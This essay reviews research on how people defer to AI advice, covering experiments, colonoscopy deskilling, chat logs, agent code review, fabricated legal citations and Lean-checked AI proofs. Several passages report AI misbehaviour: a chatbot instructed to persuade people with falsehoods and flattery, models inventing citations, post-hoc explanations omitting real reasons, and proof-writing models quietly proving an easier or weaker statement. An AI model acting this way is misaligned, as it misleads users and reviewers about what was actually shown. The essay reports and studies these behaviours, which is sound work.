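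These figures measure how readily people defer to an AI, not whether AI makes people more or less accurate overall. An equally trusting group would have scored very well with a model that gave correct answers about the films. When Marcoccia and colleagues tested several leading models, all of them got the hardest question wrong but often got the others right.

The researchers argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly to a reliable tool, since the tool was almost always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. They could reasonably expect a chatbot to do well on questions about films, and nobody told them whether their answers were right. The fall in correct answers is more troubling than the fall in refusals. On roughly 18 questions in 100, people who would probably have answered correctly on their own gave a wrong answer instead. Some of those correct answers would have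 been lucky guesses, since a question about the colour of a turtle has few plausible answers, but others must have been answers that people remembered and then abandoned.

### Is it reasonable to defer?

Deferring to a source that is usually right is sensible, even though it will sometimes lead to mistakes. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that following AI advice is usually rational, and Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Fok and Weld make the same point when they object to judging reliance by how each answer turns out.

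The puzzle results support this defence more than the phrase "cognitive surrender" suggests. If the chatbot is right on a share *q* of the puzzles, and people respond to it as they did in the first experiment, then

*share solved = q × 71.0% + (1 − q) × 31.5%*

With a chatbot that is right half the time, people solve about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 45.8% alone. They do as well with it as alone when it is right 36% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, they would solve 67%, while someone who copied every answer would solve 90%. With an AI that accurate, these people would miss more puzzles by ignoring its correct answers than by trusting its wrong ones.

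The calculation assumes that people would treat a good chatbot and a bad one alike. This is also the weak point of the defence, because deference is reasonable only if it responds to how reliable the source is and how serious a mistake would be. If people accept answers because checking isn't worth the effort, rewarding accuracy should make them reject more wrong answers while still accepting right ones. It should change very little if they have stopped thinking altogether.

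Shaw and Nave tested this with 450 people online. About half received 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. Among those who consulted the chatbot, the reward and feedback raised the rate of rejecting wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%). These people could still judge an answer, and did so more when they had a reason to.

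| Puzzles solved | No reward or feedback (%) | Reward and feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4 | 64.2 |
| Chatbot set to be right | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Chatbot set to be wrong | 30.7 | 45.5 |

But the reward and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles alone. Compared with working alone, having a wrong chatbot lowered the share of puzzles solved by about 12 points without the reward and feedback and 19 points with them. The difference between these drops is uncertain because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot, but there is no sign that wrong advice became less harmful. A chatbot that was right half the time raised the share solved by about 7 points among people without the reward and feedback and made no difference for the others, so deferring to a mediocre source made sense mainly for people who weren't going to think hard anyway.

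Participants got the money and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Marcoccia and colleagues offered money without feedback, and it helped only a little. When advice was optional, paid participants asked for it somewhat less often. In all three experiments with payment, paid participants also gave more correct answers with the AI than unpaid ones did, but the gain was only 5 to 7 points. A reward can't do much for people who have no good way to check an answer. Thinking harder about a film seldom brings back the colour of a turtle, whereas a few seconds of arithmetic can expose a wrong price for a ball.

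They could still have declined to answer, which would have saved them money in the third experiment. If the shares in the table refer to all six questions, paid participants without the AI lost an average of about 3 cents. Those with the AI got 16% of answers right and 76% wrong, and lost an average of 36 cents. The stakes were small, but the screen reminded participants of them before every question, and most apparently still saw no reason for doubt.

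### When people find out that the AI was wrong

Feedback can supply that reason. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the effect of feedback separately from that of money. In the most informative of their four experiments, 420 psychology students answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. About half then discussed five of the questions with the chatbot GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, whether true or false.

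The chatbot was right in the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure of. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the others never did. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer in the fifth conversation.

| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Gave in, with feedback (%) | Gave in, no feedback (%) |
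|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67 | 38 |
| Always wrong | 21 | 48 |

With feedback, students relied much less on a chatbot that had misled them. Without feedback, they gave in ten points more often to a chatbot that had been wrong four times than to one that had been right four times, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Across the experiments, trust tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

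The students without feedback had little evidence for judging the chatbot's accuracy. It agreed with every student on two of the first four questions and disagreed on the other two, regardless of how accurate it was. Half of each student's own answers to those questions were also wrong, although the researchers had picked ones that the student felt sure of. When the chatbot disagreed with them, the students accepted 48% of its false arguments and 81% of its true ones, but resisting the false arguments didn't make them warier later.

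The setting was harsher than ordinary use because the chatbot was told to persuade and allowed to lie. Conversation also made a difference, as 42% of students who talked with the chatbot gave in, compared with 17% of another group who saw only a line stating which answer the AI considered correct. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery early in a conversation was correlated with successful persuasion, though they didn't vary it at random.

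Together, these experiments support the objection that deferring to AI can be rational, since people mostly respond sensibly to what they know about an AI. But sensible deference can still lead to bad results, because in everyday use people often learn too late, or never, whether the advice was good, and they consult AI most about things they can't judge. For example, a person who asks a chatbot how to word a job application and gets no interview can't tell whether the wording was to blame.

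### Practice with a chatbot, exam without it

The defence is also based only on whether the immediate answer is correct. By that standard, a student who copies a correct solution has relied on the AI appropriately, but may have learned nothing from it.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025, reports a school experiment on learning with AI. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms. Over four 90-minute sessions, some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others used a tutoring version that gave teacher-designed hints without revealing the answer, and a third group had no AI. Everyone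 then took a test without help.

| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Unaided test, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% more | No difference |

These figures, from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, show that practice scores reveal little about learning. The students with the ordinary chatbot did much better than the third group in practice but clearly worse in the test. The tutoring version prevented this loss and hugely improved practice scores, but it brought no gain in the test. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), suggested that students had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch".

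Students who used AI, including high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. As with the puzzles, help made people more confident than their own ability justified.

### Experiments that found a gain

Not all later experiments show a loss. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half could use ChatGPT or any other AI for this, but none could use AI in the tests that followed.

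Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher immediately afterwards than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who averaged 50.0%, but this gain falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The earlier gain is also somewhat uncertain, because more students in the AI group admitted to breaking the rules of the first test. Excluding everyone who admitted this cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody appears to have broken the rules a week later.

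How these students used the AI may explain why they gained and the Turkish students lost. Most often, they asked it to explain ideas. Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs and found that 61% of the users only used the AI in ways like this, 9% only had it do the work for them, and most of the rest did both. The students who only had it do the work submitted by far the best essays in the first session, but they had no advantage when they wrote alone a week later. That fits the Turkish results, but it's weak evidence, because that group was only about six people and they chose for themselves how to use the AI.

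Experiments that steer people towards one kind of use are more convincing. Contractor and Reyes found six, which compared a plain AI tool with the same tool plus hints, written guidance or a requirement to take notes. Steering students to think for themselves raised later unaided scores in four of them, including the Turkish experiment. In the fifth, a specially designed tutor did no better than ordinary ChatGPT, and in the sixth, written advice reduced copying but didn't improve exam results. Telling students to use AI well may be less effective than building hints into the tool, though six experiments in different subjects can't establish that.

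Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 earlier experiments on AI and learning. On average, AI raised unaided scores by 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. This is good evidence that AI can help people learn, but weaker evidence about the chatbots that most students use, because many of the experiments tested systems built for teaching.

Results for adults at work are just as mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI did substantially worse on a later test without it. In another experiment, a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people did a work task, some of them with AI. Everyone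 then had to explain the root cause of the problem without AI, as if their boss had just asked. Contractor and Reyes report that less educated adults kept some of the benefit.

Time may matter as much as the way people use AI. The Middlebury students had a fixed period and little else to do in it, so on average those who saved time on writing spent it reading. Ordinary homework has no fixed period, and Contractor and Reyes describe a study of Chinese secondary students in which the loss in exam scores was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as much time on homework as other students scored equally well. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, reports that generative AI reduced both study time on mathematics problems and the knowledge those problems build. That study was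 not an experiment, so other changes since the release of ChatGPT could have contributed. The paper also describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI help improved people's work in mathematics and reading, but left them less persistent and less successful once they had to continue alone.

Students' expectations won't necessarily lead them to avoid such losses. At Middlebury, students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their later test score by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured effect. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points, close to the measured effect. Students can correct such beliefs when they sit exams, but a doctor who uses AI every day may never find out how well she would do without it.

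## Records of real use: logs, surveys and reported failures

Hospital records sometimes show how well doctors perform without AI after they have become used to it. Chat logs, code archives, surveys and court decisions also cover people doing their own work, often with much more at stake than in an experiment. But because researchers did not plant the AI's errors, they seldom know how many wrong answers people saw, let alone how many they accepted.

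### Colonoscopies before and after an AI arrived

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI software can analyse the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. The software isn't a language model and gives no argument for its marks, so studies of it provide evidence about the loss of skill, not about persuasion.

Budzyń and colleagues (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI software to detect polyps in some colonoscopies in late 2021. They compared only colonoscopies done without the software, 795 from the three months before it was introduced and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had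 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A drop of a fifth among such experienced doctors is alarming if the software caused it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave several reasons to doubt that it did in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been hurried or tired. The centres may have changed other routines at the same time. Three months is also a very short time to lose a skill built over decades, though it is long enough to change a habit.

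Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper does not make clear how patients ended up in the unassisted group once the software was in use. It also omits how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. The proportion of women fell from 62% before to 55% after, but this can't explain the drop in detection, because men are more likely to have adenomas. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before, compared with 27% lower in the raw figures.

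A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 5,013 colonoscopies.

| Doctors | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | After AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
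| Seven with less experience | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six with more experience | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was clearly worse afterwards, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Waiting for the software to mark something may be a habit that fades once the software is gone. It may also matter that the experienced Norwegians had little reason to rely on AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

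In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the Polish result "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors practise a task less when a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to other tasks. That is plausible, but the Polish study measured no improvement at any other task. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found only the Polish study.

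Any real loss would have to be weighed against the software's benefits. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. A patient whose doctor always has the software is probably better off overall, but a patient would be worse off if the software failed on the day of the examination or didn't recognise a growth.

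### What people type after they get an answer

Chat logs are more relevant to reasoning models because they record what users do with a written answer. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude, all from one week in January 2026 and all with several exchanges. The company used one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4, to check each conversation for 11 behaviours. It also compared the 12% of conversations in which Claude made a finished product, such as a document or an app, with the rest.

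| What the user did | All conversations (%) | With a finished product (%) | Without one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked facts | 8.7 | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| Questioned the reasoning | 15.8 | 13.0 | 16.2 |
| Pointed out missing context | 20.3 | 15.8 | 21.0 |
| Clarified the goal | 51.1 | 64.0 | 49.3 |
| Refined the result | 85.7 | 94.1 | 84.5 |

People who wanted a finished product gave more instructions and did less visible checking. The differences in checking are small, but with this many conversations they are very unlikely to be due to chance. They are also a little larger than they look, because nearly everyone with a finished product went on refining it, and people who refined a result questioned the reasoning more often (in 17.9% of conversations, compared with 3.2% for those who didn't). People with a finished product should therefore have questioned the reasoning in about 17% of conversations,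 but they did so in 13%.

One explanation is that a polished result looks as if it needs no checking, as psychologists would expect from research on fluency. Anthropic offers two others. Some of these tasks, such as designing the look of an app, involve few facts to check. People may also have tested the product elsewhere, since someone who receives a program will usually run it. The logs don't show which of these explanations apply. They also don't record when someone silently compared an answer with what they already knew, which is perhaps the most common way of checking anything.

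Conversation logs also don't show whether Claude was right. If most of its factual statements were correct and the stakes were low, checking in one conversation out of 11 might be sensible. Anthropic counts it in users' favour when they question the model's reasoning, which it describes as asking the model to explain its rationale. This is a weak check, because the model replies with an after-the-fact explanation, and in Hao and colleagues' experiment those explanations often left out the real reason.

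The sample probably makes users in general look better than they are. Anthropic left out greetings and small talk, and expects that its users were early adopters who were comfortable with AI. It also included only conversations with several exchanges, so the figures exclude people who ask one question, copy the answer and leave.

### Who reads the code that AI writes

Programmers leave better records than chatbot users. On GitHub, a website where people develop software together, a contributor proposes a change as a pull request. Others can comment on it before somebody merges it into the project. AI agents now write many pull requests by themselves, and the comments are public.

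Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the reviews of 33,596 pull requests from AI agents in projects with some popularity. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and a person took part in the review of only 16%. The researchers also compared pull requests by agents and by people within the same projects, and those counts suggest much less neglect of review than the overall figures do.

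| Review in the same projects | Written by an AI agent (%) | Written by a person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None recorded | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| By AI only | 41.0 | 34.7 |
| By people only | 5.7 | 16.5 |
| By both | 24.4 | 14.3 |

In the projects compared, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the pull requests from agents and 31% of those from humans. The worrying overall figure comes from the other projects, where 74% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review. Those projects may be lax about reviewing human code too.

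However, about a quarter of people's review comments on the agents' work were commands to an AI, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human work. Duma and colleagues put all other human comments in one category, which includes careful criticism but also "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). So a recorded review doesn't guarantee that anyone read the code closely. Even without a recorded review, the person who set the agent to work may have read everything before proposing the change.

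Review statistics depend heavily on how one classifies the developer who invoked the agent. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by that developer, while 21.5% of human pull requests had no independent reviewer. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if the developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Either choice is defensible, because the developer did not write the code but did ask for it and probably wants it to work.

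Agarwal and colleagues also followed projects over time and found that in mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests from agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen close to 14%, the long-standing level for human work. The early willingness to merge unread code may have been temporary, at least in public projects. However, they cite a study by Yu and colleagues that followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if projects tighten their rules while reviewers grow used to the agents.

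*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. The extra rounds may mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code had more problems.

Having another AI do the review seems a poor substitute for human review so far. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of 3,109 pull requests, found that projects merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. Contributors also abandoned the AI-reviewed ones more often. This is weak evidence about review quality, because maintainers may have left the changes they cared least about to the AI.

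Code is easier to check than a report or a business plan. A team can run automated tests on a code change that nobody has read, and a serious fault often shows up once the software is in use. Reports and business plans have no such tests, and nobody keeps a public archive of who read them.

### What people say they do

To study work like that, researchers mostly have to ask people about it. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used AI at work at least once a week. Participants gave 936 examples of tasks they had done with AI and described when and how they had thought critically about them. According to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025), people with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in their own skills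 reported more.

The survey results from Lee and colleagues could equally mean that AI makes people stop thinking, as commentators often claim, or that people sensibly defer to a reliable tool. Telling these apart would require knowing whether the AI's work was any good, which a survey can't establish. Cause and effect are also unclear. Confidence in the AI may lead people to check less, or people who seldom check may stay confident because they never find the mistakes.

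Lee and colleagues also describe a shift in people's thinking from producing material to verifying information, fitting the AI's text into their own work and supervising the task. This result is more interesting than the correlation because if people increasingly work as checkers, it matters more that they are bad at judging how well they check, as participants in the law-school experiment were.

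The largest survey is much less detailed. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne with the consultancy KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. According to TechInformed, 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and many reported mistakes in their work. Yet the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that more than half of all respondents were unwilling to trust AI. Employees are only part of the sample, so the two figures describe different groups. But one person could plausibly give both answers, since people often use things they say they don't trust, particularly when a deadline is near.

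The 66% is a share of people, so it doesn't measure how many AI answers went unchecked. An employee who sends an AI-drafted birthday message unread has relied on unchecked output, even if she checks every figure in her reports. Some employees will also have understated their carelessness, since few people like to admit to it, while others may have forgotten checks that took a few seconds. The interviews took place between November 2024 and January 2025, only months after the first widely known reasoning model appeared, so most of the responses must concern older kinds of chatbot.

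### Invented citations in court

Unlike surveys, court decisions can record specific errors and the people who handled them. In May 2026, Judge Jerry Edwards Jr of a district court in Louisiana penalised a lawyer for a motion that Claude had written. In the account given by The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), three people had the chance to catch the same kind of mistake.

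A lawyer wanted to keep a piece of evidence out of a personal injury case and had Claude write the motion. A law clerk read the first draft and noticed that some of the quotations were invented. The lawyer then asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the new version without reading it, believing it was accurate. The judge found seven quotations from earlier rulings that either weren't in those rulings or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI. He also granted part of the motion, so the argument had some merit despite the faulty quotations.

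The clerk and the judge both checked the document, as readers should. The lawyer had the strongest reason to check, because he had just learned that the model had invented quotations in it. Each check was also easy, since he only had to see whether a quotation appeared in a published ruling. By the earlier formula, his choice is hard to justify as a reasonable way to save effort, because the chance of an error was high, his own reputation was at stake and checking would have taken perhaps an hour. He treated the clerk's discovery as a list of errors to fix rather than as evidence about the tool, and he used the same tool to fix them.

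None of this requires a reasoning model. The best-known case, Mata v. Avianca, ended in June 2023, more than a year before OpenAI released o1. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin recounts in *AI Hallucination Cases* that two lawyers in a suit against an airline used ChatGPT for research because their subscription to a legal database was limited. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

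Charlotin told the news agency AFP that language models easily invent legal citations because citations always have the same format, so a model can fill in the template. The result looks right to a lawyer, who can't know every past case and has to look up the citation to be sure. Convincing text with no basis was therefore a problem before models wrote out their reasoning, and the written reasoning extends the same problem from citations to arguments.

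His database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI. Some entries concern lawyers and others concern people who represented themselves. The total grew from 149 in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and to 2,334 in November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

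But the number of new cases has started to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 in the fourth by 23 November. At that pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. Some of it may disappear as he adds cases from those quarters that he has not yet found. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from before 2026. He had listed only 690 by mid-December 2025, so some of those must have been added late.

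Even an exact count would not show whether one AI-assisted filing in 50 contains an invention or one in 50,000, because nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI. The database leaves out inventions that a lawyer removed before filing and those that no judge noticed. It also covers American courts better than others because their records are easier to get. Charlotin himself thinks that there aren't that many cases, all things considered, and he may well be right given how many documents courts receive.

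Tests of the tools can give an error rate because they count all the answers, not just the wrong ones. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites an article by Magesh and colleagues (2025), who found that legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they look up real documents before answering. Those rates describe the tools' answers, not what lawyers filed, and they are already old by the standards of AI. If lawyers had passed on errors at similar rates, the courts would presumably have noticed many more.

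A fall in invented cases might also hide a change in the type of error. A judge can discover with one search that a case does not exist, but she has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the argument. A better model that cites only real decisions but misreads a few of them would add fewer entries to the database, but its mistakes would take much longer to find.

### How these records compare with the experiments

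In Shaw and Nave's first experiment with puzzles, people who consulted a chatbot followed its wrong advice about 80% of the time. This rate can't be compared directly with the 66% of employees who rely on unchecked output or the 91% of Claude conversations without a visible fact check, because the laboratory rate is a share of the chatbot's wrong answers, the survey figure is a share of employees and the log figure is a share of conversations.

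The logs suggest that users check facts in 87 of every 1,000 conversations with Claude. Suppose that Claude makes an important factual mistake in 50 of those 1,000. If users choose where to check at random, they check about four of the 50 mistakes. If they check wherever an answer looks doubtful, and mistakes always look doubtful, they could catch all 50. The logs are therefore consistent with almost complete overreliance and with none. The experiments make the second possibility hard to believe, since people there were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the logs alone can't rule it out.

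There are good reasons to expect lower rates at work than in the laboratory, where people judged answers alone and for little money. The Louisiana motion went through a clerk and a judge, and a pull request usually goes through automated tests. Institutions also have time to react, which a half-hour experiment doesn't allow. Projects on GitHub seem to have started reading the agents' code after being careless at first. But having several readers helps only if they actually read the work, and each may assume that another has.

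None of these records isolates the effect of written reasoning on the people who read it. The colonoscopy software produced no text, the first invented citations came from chatbots that predate reasoning models, and Anthropic's figures do not separate users who opened a summary of the reasoning from those who didn't. A chatbot company could make that comparison with its own logs. It would need tasks whose outcome became known later, such as code that failed in use, and it would have to account for the fact that people probably open the reasoning when they already doubt the answer.

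## Proofs that machines can check and people cannot read

Mathematicians can sometimes establish that an AI's answer is right, without following its argument or waiting for its consequences, by using a proof checker. This is a program, such as Lean, that confirms each logical step of a proof written in its language. In 2026, AI models wrote proofs in Lean that are far too long for anyone to read, including one of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Few mathematicians doubt that this proof is correct, but nobody yet understands it.

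### Before language models

Proofs that nobody can read are older than AI chatbots. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) recounts that they reduced the problem to 1,936 configurations and used thousands of hours of computing time on them. Mathematicians worried that the program might contain a bug, and asked whether a truth that nobody could see for themselves still meant much.

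Thomas Hales faced a similar problem with his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. According to The Indian Express, referees at a leading journal could not certify all of it after years of work, so Hales turned to a proof checker. Translating the proof into code took about 20 work-years and produced some 500,000 lines. The checker then worked through hundreds of millions of elementary steps, which Yu and Jia estimate a person would need centuries to read.

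For a long time, most mathematicians did not use proof checkers because translating a proof into a form a machine could check took too much work. It now takes far less work. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

### How a proof checker works

About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements in which each one is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Nesterov points out in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026) that mathematicians adopted this definition but never wrote their papers that way. They leave out steps that a competent reader can fill in. A proof checker needs every step, though software can supply most of the tedious ones.

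Leonardo de Moura, who started Lean in 2013, demonstrates it with a small theorem about lists. If + means joining two lists, the theorem is

*reverse(A + B) = reverse(B) + reverse(A)*

With A = [1, 2] and B = [3], both sides are [3, 2, 1]. One example doesn't prove the general claim, so the proof builds up from short lists to longer ones. If A is empty, both sides are simply reverse(B). Otherwise A is some first item *x* followed by a shorter list A′. Reversing a list puts its first item at the end, so

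*reverse(A + B) = reverse(A′ + B) + [x] = reverse(B) + reverse(A′) + [x] = reverse(B) + reverse(A)*

The middle step applies the theorem to the shorter list A′. Since the theorem holds for the empty list, it holds for lists of one item, then two, and so on.

In Lean, the user types the statement to be proved and a few short commands, which search for the elementary steps of the proof. Lean then passes these steps to the kernel, a small program that checks each one against the rules of logic. When de Moura asks Lean to prove that reversing [1, 2, 3] gives [1, 2, 3], the commands can only reduce the claim to "False", and Lean rejects it.

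Only Lean's kernel has to be trustworthy. The commands can be full of bugs and the proof can be a language model's guess, because the kernel should reject any bad proof. This makes a Lean proof a certificate in Fok and Weld's sense.

Most proofs also draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that took nine years to write. Because a kernel is small, people can write their own. The reference kernel is written in C++, and others are written in Rust or in Lean itself. Lean (2026) hosts these kernels on a public site where anyone can submit another, because a disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug in at least one of them.

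### A valid proof of the wrong thing

The kernel checks a proof against the statement as someone typed it. Suppose a programmer mistakenly defines "reverse" to return an empty list for every input. The theorem above is still true, since both sides are now always empty, so Lean accepts it even though it no longer has anything to do with reversing lists.

Real cases are harder to spot. *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026) describes using AI to help translate a theorem into Lean. The theorem concerns how far data can be compressed if some loss is acceptable. For the borderline case, the AI had used a weaker definition of an "achievable" compression rate than the researchers intended. Lean raised no error because the weaker claim was also provable. The researchers found the mismatch by reading the statement.

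*Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) describes a related fault, in which a model rewrites a problem in an easier form and proves that version without showing that the two are equivalent. Even correct definitions can mislead. In Mathlib, dividing 1 by 0 gives 0 because every function must return some value, so a few theorems look absurd to anyone who doesn't know the convention.

No program can remove this problem completely. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) attributes this to what it calls the grounding regress. A program can check that a formal statement captures an informal question only if it has a formal version of the question. Someone then has to decide whether that version captures the question, and so on, until a person judges whether a piece of code means what people intended.

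That judgement can be quick or very slow. In *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that translates economics papers into Lean, people read only the definitions and theorem statements, and Lean checks the proofs, even if they run to hundreds of thousands of lines. But *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) mentions a project in which a team of expert mathematicians needed a month just to state a key theorem.

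### Twelve pages that a mathematician declined to read

The Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helps maintain Mathlib, gives an example of the quick kind. In July 2026, a colleague sent Buzzard an AI model's 12-page argument answering a question that Alexander Grothendieck had asked some 60 years earlier. In an ordinary group with *n* elements, combining any element with itself *n* times gives the identity. Grothendieck asked whether the same holds for group schemes, which generalise groups. The model had found a group scheme of order 4 for which it fails.

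Buzzard replied that he didn't read informal mathematics written by AI and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he had one, 1,076 lines long, written by a second model. He first looked through the file for commands that might damage his computer, since Lean is a programming language and can delete files. Then he confirmed that the theorem's statement used only concepts already in Mathlib, that it really was the claim that a counterexample exists, and that the file compiled. These checks took him less than five minutes.

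Reading the 12 pages would have taken Buzzard much longer, and he might have learned less from it. Checking the Lean file was also far more likely to catch a mistake. Earlier that month, he had read through a different AI-written document and missed a false claim, to which an AI tool then found an explicit counterexample. If an expert can miss an error in his own field, the readers in the earlier experiments had little chance of finding errors in unfamiliar material.

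Buzzard still needed expertise to recognise that the statement was the right one. He was also lucky that Mathlib already contained every concept he needed. If the model had written its own definition of a group scheme, he would have had to study that too.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and with summaries of the model's attempts, which OpenAI called "reasoning traces".

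OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. A sign error in one had also broken a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI revised 14 more.

Of the 719 remaining results, 300 (about 42%) had a Lean version by mid-October. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave 42% at the end of November. That leaves more than 400 results that someone has to read to check. Nobody seems to have counted how many of these results mathematicians have confirmed. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most to be right or repairable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones.

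Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements for the 300 matched the original problems. Checking this takes much less work than reading the proofs, but somebody has to do it for each problem.

The manuscripts have been hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

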